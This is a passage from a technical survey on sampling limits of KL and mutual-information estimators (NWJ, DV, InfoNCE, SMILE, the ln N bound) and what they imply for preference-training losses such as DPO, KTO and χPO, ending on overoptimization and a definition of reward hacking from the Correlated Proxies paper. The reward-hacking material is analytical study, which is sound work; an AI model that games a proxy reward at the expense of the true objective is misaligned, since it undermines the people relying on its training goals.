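The NWJ estimate has a variance of at least (e^KL − 1)/n for every sample size n. For the DV estimate, the bound holds only in the limit, with n times the variance approaching a value no smaller than e^KL − 1 as n grows. With n = 64, the standard deviation of the NWJ estimate is at least about 1.5 when the true KL is 5 nats and about 18.6 when it is 10 nats. To keep the variance constant as KL grows, the batch size must grow at least as fast as e^KL.

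Estimates with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 18.6 can still be identical in almost every batch. Suppose P is Q restricted to an event that has probability e^(−10) under Q, about 1 in 22,000. The density ratio is 22,026 if the event occurs and zero otherwise, and the KL divergence is exactly 10. A batch of 64 samples from Q misses the event 99.7% of the time, and the NWJ estimate is then 11. In the other 0.3% of batches it is about −333. These average to the correct value of 10, but someone who repeats the estimate a few times will probably see 11 every time and no sign of the variance. DV does worse, because in 99.7% of batches it takes the logarithm of zero and returns infinity.

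In this example the variance equals Song and Ermon's lower bound, but it is usually larger. The exact numerator of the variance, E_P[r] − 1, is the chi-squared divergence between P and Q, which is at least e^KL − 1. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart, KL is μ²/2 and the chi-squared divergence is e^(μ²) − 1, which equals e^(2KL) − 1. With 64 samples, the standard deviation of the mean ratio is then 18.6 when KL is 5 nats and about 2,750 when KL is 10 nats. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) includes a case in which the variance is infinite although KL is finite.

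Variance may exaggerate the practical difficulty, because extremely rare samples can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, reached an exponential requirement by another route. They showed that importance sampling from Q needs about e^KL samples to estimate averages under P in a fairly general setting, and that about that many suffice. Their full theorem, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates, concerns the typical size of the error instead of its square. With n = e^(KL + t) samples, the average relative error is at most

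e^(−t/4) + 2·√(Pr_P[ln r > KL + t/2]).

The second term is small only if t is large compared with the spread of ln r under P, so "about e^KL" can be off by a large factor. Reducing the first term to a tenth of its size takes 10,000 times as many samples.

Estimating KL through a different divergence does not avoid the problem if the goal is still the density ratio. *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) studies ratio estimators that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning their slope is bounded. It derives a lower bound on their error that includes a factor exponential in KL, whichever f-divergence is used for the loss. The bound applies to L_p errors with p above 1, such as root-mean-square error, which give extra weight to large mistakes.

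### The ln N limit

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves a limit on any method that guarantees a lower bound on KL divergence from samples. Suppose a method knows P completely, has N samples from Q, and returns a number B. Suppose also that, for any P and Q, B is no greater than KL(P ‖ Q) with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorem 3.1 states that B is then at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, however large the true divergence is.

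The proof mixes a small share of P into Q:

Q̃ = (1 − 1/N)·Q + (1/N)·P.

Since Q̃ is everywhere at least P/N, the density ratio P/Q̃ never exceeds N, so KL(P ‖ Q̃) is at most ln N. Each sample from Q̃ comes from Q with probability 1 − 1/N, so N samples all come from Q with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least ¼ for N ≥ 2. If B exceeded ln N with probability more than 4δ on N samples from Q, it would therefore exceed ln N with probability more than ¼ × 4δ = δ on N samples from Q̃. That would violate the guarantee, because the true divergence for Q̃ is at most ln N.

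With 27,000 samples, ln N is about 10.2 nats. Certifying a divergence of 20 nats would take at least 485 million samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for the more common case where the method has only samples from both distributions. For mutual information estimated from N sampled pairs, McAllester and Stratos prove a slightly looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 at 99% confidence, or 25.4 nats for 27,000 pairs.

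The theorem limits what a method can guarantee, but the method can still output larger values. If no outcome appears in both samples, a flexible critic can give a score of F to every sample from P and zero to every sample from Q. The DV estimate is then F, which can be as large as the critic's range allows even if the distributions are nearly identical. An estimate above ln N can also be correct, but the samples alone are not enough to show that it is. The limit does not apply to upper bounds or to methods that assume something about the distributions. It also restricts nothing at confidence levels of 75% or below, where 1 − 4δ is zero or negative.

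This result contradicts a theorem in the MINE paper. Belghazi and colleagues assumed that the critic's score T lies between −M and M, and concluded that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with M. McAllester and Stratos traced the discrepancy to the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample mean can stray from the true mean, given the range of the variable. The proof uses M, the limit on T, where it should use the limit on e^T, which is e^M. For M = 10, the proof therefore uses 10 instead of 22,026. The required sample size depends on the square of this number, so the theorem understates it by a factor of more than a million. A large KL also requires a large M, because the DV bound cannot exceed 2M. Estimating a KL of 20 nats, for example, requires M to be at least 10.

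*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found a corresponding pattern in practice, with estimates consistently leveling off when the true value is high. It argues that every distribution-free estimator, not only those that provide lower bounds, needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information. In its example, one variable has n equally likely values and is completely determined by another. Their mutual information is ln n, and a sample smaller than n cannot include all the values.

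### Assumptions and estimators that help

Estimation is much easier if the density ratio is known to be moderate. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the error of their KL estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when every candidate ratio lies between two positive constants and the class of candidates is smooth enough, so four times the data halves the error. This is consistent with the ln N limit because KL is at most ln K when the ratio is at most K. The ratio itself is harder to learn than the divergence. For ratios with two derivatives in three dimensions, the error shrinks as n^(−2/7), so halving it takes about 11 times the data, and no estimator can achieve a better rate. *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025) proves explicit error bounds for a neural network estimator based on the DV form.

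Without such assumptions, an estimator can reduce its variance by accepting a ceiling. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), whose loss is known as InfoNCE, combines one sample x₁ from P with K − 1 samples from Q and averages

ln[f(x₁) / (mean of f over all K samples)]

over many such groups, where f is a positive critic. Because f(x₁) is one of the K terms in the mean, the fraction cannot exceed K, and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With K = 64 the ceiling is 4.16 nats, whether the true KL is 5 or 500.

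InfoNCE underestimates the KL divergence even when the true value is below the estimator's ceiling of ln K. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) showed that InfoNCE is a lower bound on a generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, and that its value is at most KL − ln(1 + (e^KL − 1)/K). For a true KL of 4 nats and K = 64, this bound is 3.39 nats. Poole and colleagues designed a family of estimators between CPC and NWJ with a ceiling of ln(K/α), where α is adjustable. Lowering α raises the ceiling and reduces the bias, but increases the variance.

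Song and Ermon instead clipped extreme density ratios. Their estimator, SMILE, is

mean_P[T] − ln mean_Q[clip(e^T)],

where clip replaces values above e^τ with e^τ and values below e^(−τ) with e^(−τ). If the critic is correct, the clipped ratio is never above e^τ and averages at most 1 + e^(−τ), so the variance of its mean is at most (e^τ + 1)/n for any KL. (The bound printed in the paper is about a quarter of this for large τ, but it fails if P is Q restricted to an event of probability e^(−τ).) In tests on 20-dimensional normal distributions, SMILE had nearly a hundred times less variance than NWJ with similar bias. But clipping can also cause large errors, and SMILE is not a lower bound. In the example of the 1-in-22,000 event, SMILE with τ = 5 gives 14.3 instead of 10, even with unlimited data.

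A recent result concerns cases where the density ratio is known up to a constant factor, so that no critic is necessary. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, divide the ratios of N samples from Q by their total, which gives weights λ₁, …, λ_N that add up to one, and estimate KL as

Σ λᵢ·ln(Nλᵢ).

The estimate is zero if all the weights are equal and ln N if one sample has all the weight. Its average is provably less than the true KL plus ln 2 (about 0.69), for any N and with no limit on the ratios. A numerical search suggests that the largest excess over the true KL may be only about 0.15. Since the estimate always lies between zero and ln N, its standard deviation with 64 samples cannot exceed 2.1, compared with at least 18.6 for NWJ at 10 nats. But like CPC, it cannot exceed ln N, so it is reliably too low for large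 divergences.

McAllester and Stratos avoided both the ceiling and the exponential average by not requiring their estimate to be a lower bound. Mutual information is the entropy of X minus the entropy of X given Y. Their difference-of-entropies estimator fits one probability model to X and another to X given Y, then estimates each entropy as the corresponding model's average −ln q(x) on the data. The sampling error is moderate because the estimator never averages an exponential. If −ln q(x) lies between zero and F, then with probability 1 − δ the average over N samples is within F·√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of its true value. For F = 1,000 nats, N = 27,000 and 95% confidence, this margin is 8.3 nats, which is small enough to measure entropies of several hundred nats.

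The comparison trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on pairs of 128-dimensional normal variables, in batches of 128 pairs. The natural logarithm of the batch size is 4.85.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DV | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| CPC | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies, normal model | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |
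| Difference of entropies, logistic model | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |

These results are best cases, because McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator's settings to get as close as possible to the true answer. They report that DV, MINE and NWJ were very unstable and often failed numerically. The test also favors the difference of entropies, because simple models fit normal data well. However, the logistic model did just as well, even though it has the wrong shape for normal data. On real text, the difference of entropies gave about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English–German translations. For randomly shuffled pairs it gave about −2.5 bits, which is close to the correct value of zero, although mutual information can't be negative.

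Such an estimate can err in either direction because each model's entropy estimate is too high. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) shows that the bias of a similar estimator depends on the difference between the two models' errors, each measured as a KL divergence from the true distribution, so equal errors cancel.

Other approaches change what is estimated. Telescoping estimation splits a large divergence into a chain of smaller ones. Ozair and colleagues replace KL with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Its critic has a limited slope, so a tiny difference between samples cannot produce an enormous difference in their scores.

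### Self-consistency tests

Accuracy on normal distributions is weak evidence of accuracy on complex data, where the true mutual information is unknown. Song and Ermon therefore tested whether estimates had properties that mutual information must have whatever its value. They estimated the mutual information between an image and a copy showing only its top rows, using images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The estimators were CPC, MINE, SMILE and a generative method that, like the difference of entropies, fits probability models to the data.

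The independence test used copies with no visible rows, for which the estimate should be zero. All the estimators passed except the generative one. The data-processing test added a second copy of the same image with fewer visible rows, which contributes nothing new, so the estimate should not change. CPC and SMILE did well, but MINE failed on MNIST and the generative method failed on CIFAR-10. The additivity test added a second, unrelated image with its own partial copy, which should double the estimate. It did so only for the generative method. For the others, the ratio of the two-image estimate to the one-image estimate fell toward 1 as more rows became visible.

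None of the estimators passed all three tests. The critic-based ones failed when mutual information was high, and the generative one failed when it was low. Song and Ermon concluded that something other than maximizing mutual information may explain why models trained with these estimators succeed.

Ryu and colleagues later found evidence for this view. An InfoNCE critic learns the density ratio only up to an unknown constant. To determine the constant, they added groups that contain only samples from Q and trained the critic to recognize those as well. Averaging the log of the learned ratio over samples from P then gives an estimate that isn't a lower bound, so the ln N limit does not apply to it. This estimator gave the most accurate mutual information estimates in their experiments, but image representations trained with the same loss were no better than those trained with ordinary InfoNCE.

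## Which of these theorems carry over to preference losses

The theorems on sampling error limit how accurately one can estimate a divergence. Preference training uses the critic, which is a function of the policy, and not the estimate itself. These theorems therefore matter for a preference loss only if the same error also distorts the policy. Whether it does depends on the form of the loss.

The link functions of Haldar and colleagues give three more losses to set beside DPO, KTO, BCO and KLDO:

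L_KL = −E₊[r̂] + E₋[e^(r̂−1)]

L_χ² = −E₊[r̂] + E₋[r̂ + r̂²/4]

L_RKL = E₊[e^(−r̂)] + E₋[r̂] − 1

In the table, "pull" means how strongly the loss pushes on the implicit reward of a response that the policy already scores correctly by a wide margin.

| Loss | Upper limit of the divergence | Where an exponential enters | Pull when well separated | Relevant theorem | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
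| DPO | ln 2 | Nowhere | Fades to zero | Bounds on learning the density ratio | Inflated margins, then stalled learning |
| KTO | 1 | Nowhere | Fades to zero | Upward bias of total variation | Neglect of badly misjudged responses |
| BCO | ln 2 | Nowhere | Fades to zero | Bounds on learning the density ratio | Same as DPO |
| KLDO | None | Average over rejected responses, inside a logarithm | Constant in total | Variance for large samples, batch bias, ln N limit | Noisy, biased gradients and runaway rewards |
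| KL | None | Average over rejected responses | Constant for preferred, fades for rejected | Variance, ln N limit | Noisy gradients and runaway rewards |
| Chi-squared | None | In the final policy, not the loss | Constant for preferred, reverses for rejected | Variance, in a stronger form | One response takes nearly all the probability |
| Reverse KL | None | Average over preferred responses | Fades for preferred, constant for rejected | Variance and ln N limit, with the groups swapped | Noisy gradients, rejected responses pushed down without end |

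Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that divergences with the same guarantees in the limit may train differently on finite samples. The theorems suggest three such differences.

### Prediction one: overfitted margins

In the earlier example of a prompt with two responses, raters prefer A to B 90% of the time. The correct margin is 2.20, and the true divergence between the ordered pairs and their swapped versions is 0.368. Now suppose the dataset contains only five comparisons.

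| Wins for A | Probability | Fitted DPO margin | Estimated divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | Infinite | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 1.39 | 0.193 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.009 | Negative | 0.020 or more |

More often than not, A wins all five comparisons and the fitted margin goes to infinity, whatever the value of β. The estimated divergence is then too high, but it can't exceed ln 2. Its average over all possible datasets is 0.474, about 0.11 too high. The divergence is therefore easier to estimate than the ratio. With KLDO, even the divergence is hard to estimate, because the estimate has no upper limit and grows with the margin when A wins every time.

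The margin remains hard to estimate even after B has won a comparison. In large samples, the variance of the fitted margin m is about (e^m + 2 + e^(−m))/n for n comparisons. Reducing its standard error to 0.5 takes about 44 comparisons when the true preference is 90%, but about 4,000 when it is 99.9%. So the number of comparisons DPO needs for a given precision also grows exponentially with the size of the margin, although its loss never averages an exponential. The policy depends on the ratio, as the ratio-matching method of Kim and colleagues makes explicit.

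Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made the core of this argument for IPO, without using divergence estimation. They also suggested that RLHF may suffer less because, in practice, regularization keeps its separate reward model from reaching the infinite rewards needed to fit unanimous data. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Their small experiments had three possible responses. In one, each pair appeared once and the labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. They think responses that never win are more common in real data, and DPO drives the probability of such a response to zero. If every response appears in just one pair, every rejected response is one that never wins.

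Many public datasets have only one label per pair. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that the minimizers of DPO and f-DPO on such data do not depend on the reference model, whatever the penalty strength. *Alignment as Distribution Learning* argues that the standard RLHF objective itself tends toward deterministic solutions, and that DPO inherits this tendency.

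The harm from an infinite margin depends on β. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the ideal policy at β = 5 favors A by only 1.6 to one, so a policy that always chooses A over B is badly wrong. At β = 0.1, the ideal odds are already 3.5 billion to one, and raising them to infinity makes no observable difference. The harm at small β comes from minority labels. With a single comparison per pair, the label favors B one time in ten, and DPO then drives the odds toward infinity in favor of B.

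IPO is much less sensitive to sampling noise. Its best margin is (2p − 1)/2 when A wins a share p of comparisons, so if A's true win rate is 0.9, five straight wins give a margin of 0.5 and unlimited data give 0.4. But *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target margin of ½ for every pair in the dataset, which amplifies the signal from nearly tied pairs and dampens it for pairs with a clear winner. Several labels per pair would restore the distinction, because wins and losses would average out to different margins. With one label per pair, IPO can distinguish close pairs from clear ones only by generalizing across pairs.

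Some overshooting does not depend on sample size. Suppose raters prefer A 90% of the time, and the reference model already gives A 90% of the time. DPO at β = 1 multiplies the model's odds of nine to one by the raters' odds of nine to one, so the policy gives A 98.8% of the time. A larger β would reduce the overshoot, but also the improvement on prompts where the reference model does badly. Hu and colleagues prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO, IPO and f-DPO, has this trade-off. A fall in quality therefore supports the overfitting prediction only if more labels would make the fall smaller.

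### Prediction two: noisy gradients or vanishing ones

The next table gives the pull on a single response, ignoring KTO's reference point and BCO's shift. "Wrong" means an implicit reward of 5 for a rejected response or −5 for a preferred one, and "right" means the reverse.

| Loss | Rejected, wrong | Rejected, right | Preferred, wrong | Preferred, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
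| BCO | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| KL | 54.6 | 0.002 | 1 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 148 | 0.007 |

The chi-squared loss pushes a rejected response's implicit reward back up once it falls below −2. DPO behaves like BCO, with the margin in place of the reward.

With KLDO, the weight on each rejected response depends on the others. If a batch has 32 rejected responses, one scoring 5 and the rest 0, the one scoring 5 gets 83% of the weight on the rejected side. Those weights still sum to 1, so the batch cannot produce an enormous step. The moving average that corrects KLDO's bias removes this protection. If the average is still at 1 from earlier batches, the same response gets a weight of 4.6, compared with a total of 1 for all the preferred responses.

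Song and Ermon's variance theorem applies almost unchanged to the KL loss, with the preferred distribution as P and the rejected one as Q. Near the optimum, the weights e^(r̂−1) are the density ratios, and their mean over n rejected responses has variance of at least (e^KL − 1)/n. The same reasoning gives a larger lower bound for chi-squared, because its best critic requires averaging the squared ratio, and that average has variance of at least e^(2KL)·(e^KL − 1)/n.

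Density ratios can be very uneven even when the divergence is modest. In the earlier example of pairs ranked without error, a response that beats a share F of the alternatives has a density ratio of F/(1 − F). The KL divergence is exactly 1 nat, so the theorem's floor on the variance is only 1.7/n, but the true variance is infinite. The chi-squared divergence is also infinite, so with an unconstrained critic the chi-squared loss has no minimum even on unlimited data. Rater error helps by bounding the ratio, which never exceeds 9 if raters flip 10% of labels at random.

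Bounded losses have the opposite problem. Once DPO has separated a pair by a margin of 5, the pair's gradient weight is below 1% of its maximum, and most of the remaining gradient comes from pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Some of these will be mislabeled. KTO saturates in both directions, so it largely ignores them, which can help when the labels are wrong but hurt when they are right.

A spike in DPO's gradient would not confirm the variance theorem, even though *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* interprets DPO in Donsker–Varadhan terms. Each response contributes the derivative of the loss with respect to its log-probability, multiplied by the gradient of that log-probability. The first factor cannot exceed β in magnitude, so a spike would have to come from the second, which depends on how the network computes log-probabilities.

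### Prediction three: data needs that grow exponentially

If data needs grow exponentially with a divergence, the estimate depends heavily on which divergence is used. In the 90% example, the KL divergence between preferred and rejected responses is 1.76 nats, and e^1.76 is about 6. But even a modest preference can require a large change in the policy, because the policy's log-odds must change by the margin divided by β. With a margin of 2.20 and β = 0.1, that change is 22 nats, and e^22 is about 3.5 billion.

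How far a change of 22 nats in the log-odds moves the policy from the reference model depends on how often the reference model gives A. If it gives A half the time, the policy can at most double A's probability, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it gives A once in a million responses, the ideal policy still gives A 99.97% of the time, and the divergence is 13.8 nats. Language models are often closer to the second case, since the reference model may rarely write even a good response.

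We can measure this drift by averaging the log density ratio over the policy's own responses, since both models' probabilities are known. This calculation involves no exponential. Finding out whether those responses are good is harder. If raters see only samples from the reference model, A turns up about once in a million, in line with the e^KL samples that importance sampling needs. If a person or a stronger model writes A into the dataset, raters can judge it without all that sampling.

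The prediction therefore depends on where the rated responses come from. The amount of data needed should grow exponentially with the policy's drift if the responses come from the reference model, but much more slowly if they resemble what the final policy will write. Coverage, the match between the data and the target policy's responses, then matters more than the number of pairs.

### Four objections

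Nobody reads off the divergence during training, so errors in its value may not matter. Song and Ermon note that an estimate wrong by a constant factor can still be useful for maximizing or minimizing mutual information. The ln N limit is therefore not a direct concern, because no preference method needs a certified lower bound. The argument is weaker against the other predictions. Adding a constant to every implicit reward for a prompt is harmless to DPO, but doubling the rewards has the same effect on the policy as halving β. Doubling preserves the ranking of responses but changes the balance between preference and drift. In the example, a shift of 22 nats becomes 44.

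The ln N limit also holds only for methods that assume nothing about the distributions, a condition McAllester and Stratos stress is important. Their proof mixes a small share of P into Q, too small to show up in the sample. A pretrained language model already excludes many such possibilities. It can treat a thousand differently worded refusals as instances of one behavior, so that one label on each informs the same margin. At a true preference of 90%, the standard error of that margin is only about 0.1, and the overfitting problem nearly vanishes. If the network instead memorizes each pair separately, every margin still grows without bound. Large networks can do both, so the theorem doesn't determine which will happen. Built-in assumptions can also be wrong. The talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* treats DPO as fitting rewards from a family that may not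 include the true one, a problem that more data would not fix.

A third objection concerns the variance theorem. Song and Ermon attribute the high variance to estimating the average density ratio from samples. But for any policy, the ratio of policy to reference probabilities averages exactly 1 over the reference model's responses. If β were 1 and the rejected responses came from the reference model, KLDO's second term would be ln 1 = 0, and the loss would only raise the log-probability of preferred responses, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

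Rejected responses are the losers of comparisons and need not come from the reference model. When they do, a small β limits the noise in the KL loss's weights, however far the policy moves. The exponential e^r̂ equals (π/π_ref)^β, and for β ≤ ½ the average of its square over the reference model's responses is at most 1. If both responses in every pair come from that model, no response is more than twice as common among the rejected ones, so the average square over rejected responses is at most 2. The infinite variance in the example of perfect rankings arises with a critic that no policy can represent under these conditions.

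The same guarantee does not hold for KLDO, because KLDO divides by the average of e^r̂, which can become very small. It also does not hold for rejected responses from other models or people. At β = 0.1, a response has an implicit reward of 5 only if the policy makes it e^50 times as likely as the reference model does. The reference model produces such a response with probability at most e^(−50), but another model or a person could easily write one.

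Finally, training stops long before any margin becomes infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard defense, and it is effective for DPO because the loss saturates. If gradient descent acted directly on the margin of a pair whose labels all favor A, DPO would take over 2,000 times as long to reach a margin of 10 as to reach 2.20. KLDO, whose gradient is constant, would take less than five times as long.

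No single stopping time suits every pair. By the time an isolated pair with one label reaches a margin of 2.20, a similar pair with a true preference of 60% has reached it too, although its correct margin is 0.41. At β = 0.1, that is an overshoot of 18 nats. IPO's uniform target has a similar problem. Stopping early also weakens the link between DPO and RLHF, because that link assumes that training reaches the unconstrained optimum. In a small simulation, Hu and colleagues added the same weight penalty to both methods, and the resulting policies moved further apart as the penalty grew.

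### Observations that would test the predictions

A model getting worse as it drifts would be consistent with all three predictions, and also with the overshooting that Hu and colleagues prove for unlimited data. To distinguish between these explanations, tests have to change one factor at a time, such as the number of labels per pair, the source of the responses or the shape of the loss.

| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
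|---|---|---|
| Overfitted margins | Loss on new comparisons rises while training margins keep growing, and extra labels per pair or IPO's finite target reduce the damage | Quality falls just as much with IPO or with many labels per pair |
| Noisy or vanishing gradients | A few rejected responses cause most of the spikes in the KL and KLDO losses, while DPO and BCO gradients shrink as margins grow | KLDO is no noisier than BCO on the same batches, even with rejected responses from other models |
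| Exponential data needs | With responses from the reference model, each additional nat of drift multiplies the number of pairs needed | A small dataset of the reference model's own responses moves the policy by tens of nats and quality holds up on new prompts |

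## Coverage and sample-size guarantees for preference learning

If raters see only the reference model's responses, they will seldom see the good responses that it rarely writes. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset, measures this problem with coverage coefficients. Results from that field include guarantees for preference training itself and examples in which every algorithm needs a very large dataset to succeed.

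### Coverage coefficients

Suppose every rated response comes from the reference model. A policy's coverage coefficient is then its average density ratio,

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

A low coefficient means good coverage, and the reference model has a coefficient of 1. In the two-response example, a policy that refuses 80% of the time has a coefficient of 1.36 if the reference model refuses 50% of the time, and 40.6 if the reference model refuses 99.9% of the time. If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference model gives that response with probability p, the policy's coefficient is 1/p. Some theorems use a stricter measure, the largest density ratio instead of the average.

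Written as an average over the reference model's responses, the coefficient is one plus a chi-squared divergence:

C(π) = E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

The chi-squared divergence is also the exact variance of the density ratio in Song and Ermon's theorem, where it is at least e^KL − 1. C(π) is therefore at least e^KL, so a data requirement proportional to C(π) grows at least exponentially with the policy's drift, measured by KL.

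The coefficient matters because it limits how much an error in the estimated rewards can grow when the policy changes. Let Δ be the error in a response's estimated reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[|Δ|] ≤ √C(π) · √E_ref[Δ²].

If the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is 0.1, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.12 when C is 1.36 and at most 0.64 when C is 40.6. For a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response, the bound is 100, which is uninformative if rewards run from 0 to 1.

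A learner that chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward tends to choose one whose reward it has overestimated, and the worst overestimates occur where coverage is poor. The amount of data it needs therefore depends on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class (all-policy coverage). A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, so the amount of data it needs can depend on the target policy's coefficient alone (single-policy coverage).

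### Why a KL penalty is too weak

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty on drift in RLHF and DPO does not make them pessimistic enough, because KL is the wrong measure of drift.

Let s be the root-mean-square reward error on the reference model's responses. For a policy with coverage coefficient C, this error can make the reward look too high by about √C·s. Subtracting a penalty of β·C limits the remaining overestimate, √C·s − β·C, to at most s²/(4β) for every value of C. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because KL is at most ln C and √C·s − β·ln C grows without bound as C increases. For example, a policy that always gives a response with one-in-a-million probability under the reference model has a C of one million but a KL divergence of only 13.8.

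Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and a reward model assigns a reward of 1 to one very rare response and 0 to everything else. The best policy under the KL penalty alone makes that response about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does, compared with only 8.8 times under the combined penalty.

A stronger KL penalty, with β = 0.46, could also reduce the factor to 8.8, but it would limit learning about common responses too. For example, if the reference model gives two responses equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0, the policy would still choose the worse one 10% of the time, compared with 0.03% under the combined penalty with β = 0.1.

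### χPO

The combined penalty leads to a loss that differs from DPO by one line of code. Where DPO uses β·ln u for a response with density ratio u, χPO uses β·(u + ln u):

L_χPO = −E[log σ(clip(β·φ(u_w) − β·φ(u_l)))], where φ(u) = u + ln u.

χPO clips the margin to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. The logarithm is necessary because a pure chi-squared penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. Apart from the clip, χPO is f-DPO with f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u ln u.

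The main theorem compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π′. It assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy class Π is finite and contains the best policy under the combined penalty. It also assumes that the implicit rewards of two responses never differ by more than some V. With probability 1 − δ and a suitable β,

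J(π′) − J(π̂) ≲ V·e^(2R)·√(C(π′)·ln(|Π|/δ)/n),

where J is the average true reward, n is the number of pairs and ≲ hides a constant factor. The number of pairs needed to come within ε of π′ is proportional to C(π′)/ε². This is single-policy coverage: other policies in the class may have terrible coverage without affecting the result.

The suitable β depends on C(π′), which is unknown in practice. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for every π′ at once, but the number of pairs needed then grows with the square of C(π′).

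The bound can also be useless when R or ln|Π| is large. The required number of pairs grows as e^(4R), which is 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this growth to the Bradley–Terry model, in which large reward gaps, like DPO's large margins, take many comparisons to measure. A class of policies that can memorize any labeling of n pairs has at least 2^n members, so ln|Π|/n is at least 0.69 and the bound never shrinks. The theorem is therefore useful only if the class cannot memorize labels in this way, which excludes the memorization that causes DPO's infinite margins, although the clip removes the incentive to push a margin beyond 2R.

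To show how DPO fails, Huang and colleagues constructed an example with one prompt and four responses.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choice | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare, good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare, bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Common, bad | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that one of the two reward functions is correct, but not which one. For large n, about 14% of datasets with n pairs contain neither rare response, and both reward functions fit those datasets equally well. No algorithm can reliably find the good rare response, but the safe choice has a coefficient of only 2, so a learner should be able to match the safe choice's reward of 0.5.

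Suppose the learner picks the mistaken reward function, with n = 10 and β = 0.1. DPO gives the rare bad response 94% of the time, although that response never appears in the data. The probability of the safe choice falls from 50% to 6%. Every response in the dataset becomes less likely, a pattern others have also observed in real DPO training. χPO gives the safe choice 72% of the time and the rare bad response 26%.

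A direct calculation for this example with n = 10,000 and β = 0.11 shows that DPO's average reward is only 0.01 below that of the safe choice. The claim in the paper's main text that no β gives DPO a good compromise here is therefore too strong. χPO still does much better, with a shortfall of about 0.0003 at its best β. Huang and colleagues refer to a more elaborate example in their appendix for a version of the failure that covers every β.

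The experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and Pythia-1b, a small open model. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged a trained model's summary better than a baseline. The ranges are standard errors over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
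| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch (one pass through the data), the two methods perform about equally, but χPO tolerates long training and a small β far better. Part of this advantage arises because the same β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, and χPO's policies did stay closer to the reference model. Comparing the methods at equal drift from the reference model would show how much of the advantage has another source. χPO also lost eight points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05, so it reduces overoptimization but does not eliminate it.

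### Chi-squared and reward hacking

Chi-squared regularization also limits the damage from reward errors that more data would not fix. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the behavior of some base policy, and reward hacking as what happens when optimizing the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but optimizing it breaks the correlation.

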